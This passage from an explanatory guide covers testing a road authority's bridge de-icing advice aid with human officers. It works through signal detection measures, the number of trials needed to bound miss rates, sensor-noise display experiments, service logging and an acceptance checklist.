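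Even behaviour can mislead if the tester records only whether officers agreed with the aid, since they might have made the same choice without it. In most of the experiments in the review, participants therefore made a decision before seeing the advice and again afterwards. That would change the job on the bridge, where the officer normally sees the advice from the start. Comparing officers who have the aid with officers who don't would avoid the problem but would need more participants.

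### Better judgment or just more caution

A new indicator may lead officers to reject more bad advice simply because they reject more advice overall. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general tendency to reject advice. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people checking AI outputs.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. Let *H* be the share of correct advice that officers follow and *F* the share of incorrect advice they follow. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then:

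- Sensitivity, *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well officers tell good advice from bad. It is 0 if they follow both equally often.
- The criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures their general tendency. It is negative if they lean towards accepting advice and positive if they lean towards rejecting it.

Suppose officers get 100 correct and 100 incorrect pieces of advice with each of three displays:

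| Display | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | *d*′ | *c* | Right decisions in the test | Right decisions if 90% of advice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 60 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 65% | 85% |
| New A | 70 | 31 | 1.02 | −0.01 | 70% | 70% |
| New B | 88 | 25 | 1.85 | −0.25 | 82% | 87% |

Display A makes officers more cautious but hardly changes *d*′. The added caution halves the amount of bad advice they follow and raises their score in a test where half the advice is wrong. In service, where most of the advice is right, the same caution would make their decisions worse. Display B improves their judgment, which helps in both settings.

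More caution is sometimes the right response, for example when the probe is lost and the aid is silent. The tester should therefore calculate *d*′ and *c* separately for warnings and for silence, and check whether *c* moved in the direction that the consequences of errors justify.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy concealed such a shift. It asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, and others had various kinds of AI support, which was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who got a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their criterion for saying so was 0.19 lower than that of people without help, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with explanations and uncertainty cues. These were lay people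 solving word puzzles, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over to a control room, but the result is a reason not to assume that showing uncertainty makes people more careful.

In a small test, an officer might follow all ten pieces of correct advice, which makes *H* 100% and *z*(*H*) infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the number followed and one to the total. Here that gives 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95%. A figure from ten trials is still rough, so it is better to estimate *d*′ from many trials.

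### How many trials are enough

Suppose the road authority will accept the design only if officers miss fewer than 5% of probe failures. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials would be 0.95 to the power *n*. That chance is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59. So 59 trials without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 trials without a miss.

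The test often fails good designs. Even if officers really miss only 1% of failures, there is a 45% chance of at least one miss in 59 trials, which is enough to fail the design. A plan that allows one miss needs 93 trials and would pass the same design 76% of the time. The tester has to choose between the plans in advance, because starting with 59 trials and extending to 93 after a single miss would raise the chance of passing a design with a 5% miss rate to about 7.5%.

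The calculation also covers only one kind of fault. If the tester divides 59 clean trials among four kinds, each kind gets about 15, which is only enough to show that its miss rate is below about 18%.

The trials must also be independent, and repeated trials on a few officers are not. Suppose one officer in 20 does not understand the dashes and misses every probe failure, while the others miss none. The overall miss rate is 5%. If 60 officers each do one trial, the trials are independent and the chance of seeing no miss is about 5%. If six officers each do ten trials, the chance is 74%, because the six will probably not include anyone who misunderstands the dashes.

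Repeated trials also lead officers to expect faults. After the first one, they watch for another, so later trials measure how well they find faults they are looking for. On a real night, the last probe failure may have been weeks ago. Each officer's first, unexpected fault is therefore the most realistic trial, and it can be run only once.

Few road authorities have 59 duty officers. An authority with 12 could recruit more from its neighbours or accept a weaker conclusion, since 12 first trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 22%. Spreading a few faults over many ordinary simulator shifts would make officers less likely to expect a fault, but it wouldn't make the trials independent. Under the NRC model, testers should also allow a margin of error, because performance may vary more in real operation than in the test.

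### An experiment on noisy sensors

*Ecological interface design and sensor noise* (St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente, 2013) is a useful model for comparing two displays. Ecological interfaces, like the graphical display in the pasteuriser experiment, show how readings relate to one another. A tank display might join the inflow to the outflow with a line whose slope shows whether the tank is filling. The worry was that one bad sensor could distort the whole display. In earlier research for the NRC, one failed sensor out of 35 made a graphical display of a reactor very hard to interpret, even though the plant was in a normal state.

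St-Cyr and colleagues gradually increased the noise in selected sensors of a simulated heating and water process, and compared people using an ecological interface with people using a conventional one. At every level of noise, those with the ecological interface reached their targets significantly faster. They also had fewer and shorter swings around the targets.

An experiment that St-Cyr reported in 2006 had less favourable results for the graphical display. It also added noise to selected sensors, and it tested 20 students. As the noise increased, the group using the graphical display became slower and less steady, while the group using the conventional display was unaffected. The two findings are compatible, because a group can lose part of its lead and still be ahead. A tester should therefore report both how well each display works at a given level of degradation and how quickly its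 users' performance declines as degradation increases.

The bridge test can copy several features of this work: a comparison group, several levels of degradation, disturbances to particular sensors like those a real fault would cause, and measurements of results instead of opinions. Giving the noise levels in a different order to different people would be better than raising the noise over time. In a related experiment, 20 students completed 110 trials each, with normal noise for the first 60 and then steps up to ten times normal. By the noisiest trials the students had also had the most practice, which may have hidden some of the harm. These experiments compared ways of displaying readings, so they don't show how well a mark on a noisy sensor would work.

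### What to log in service

No simulation covers every fault, so testing has to continue after approval. Each time an input's status changes, the log should record the raw reading with its status code, what the screen showed, the aid's advice, and what the officer did and when. It should also record when the input recovered and when the officer went back to using the advice. These records give the same kind of intervals that NHTSA asked Tesla for. The log should also include the software version so that the authority can compare results before and after an update.

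The log also has to cover nights when nothing looks wrong. If patrols go out only when something does, nobody will find out how often the aid was wrong on the other nights. The authority could check the road on one in 20 of those nights, chosen at random.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends tracking how often people reject or correct a system's output, their reasons, and how long they spend on each review. It cautions that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. An officer who overrules the aid on 30% of nights may be catching its errors or rejecting good advice, and only the patrol's findings and a review of individual cases can show which. Review times are also ambiguous, since an officer who acknowledges every alert within a second may be an expert or may have stopped reading them.

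### Acceptance checklist

| Before approval | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| The tester has injected every fault on the designer's list, or recorded it as a known gap | The screen shows a normal value during an injected fault, and nobody can explain why |
| Officers notice the fault under normal workload | They first hear of it from a patrol or a phone call |
| They know which function it affects | They ignore warnings because the probe is lost, or trust silence as much as before |
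| They complete the right action in time | The patrol reports after the road could have frozen |
| They tell good advice from bad | They reject more of both, and *d*′ stays the same |
| They still check values that have no mark | They leave the bridge open while the camera shows frost |
| They return to normal use after recovery | The input is steady, but the advice stays switched off for the rest of the night |
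| Enough officers have faced a first, unexpected fault | The misses all come from one or two people, or stop after the first fault |
| The log can reconstruct a night | It holds the temperature but not its status code, so a failed probe looks like mild weather |
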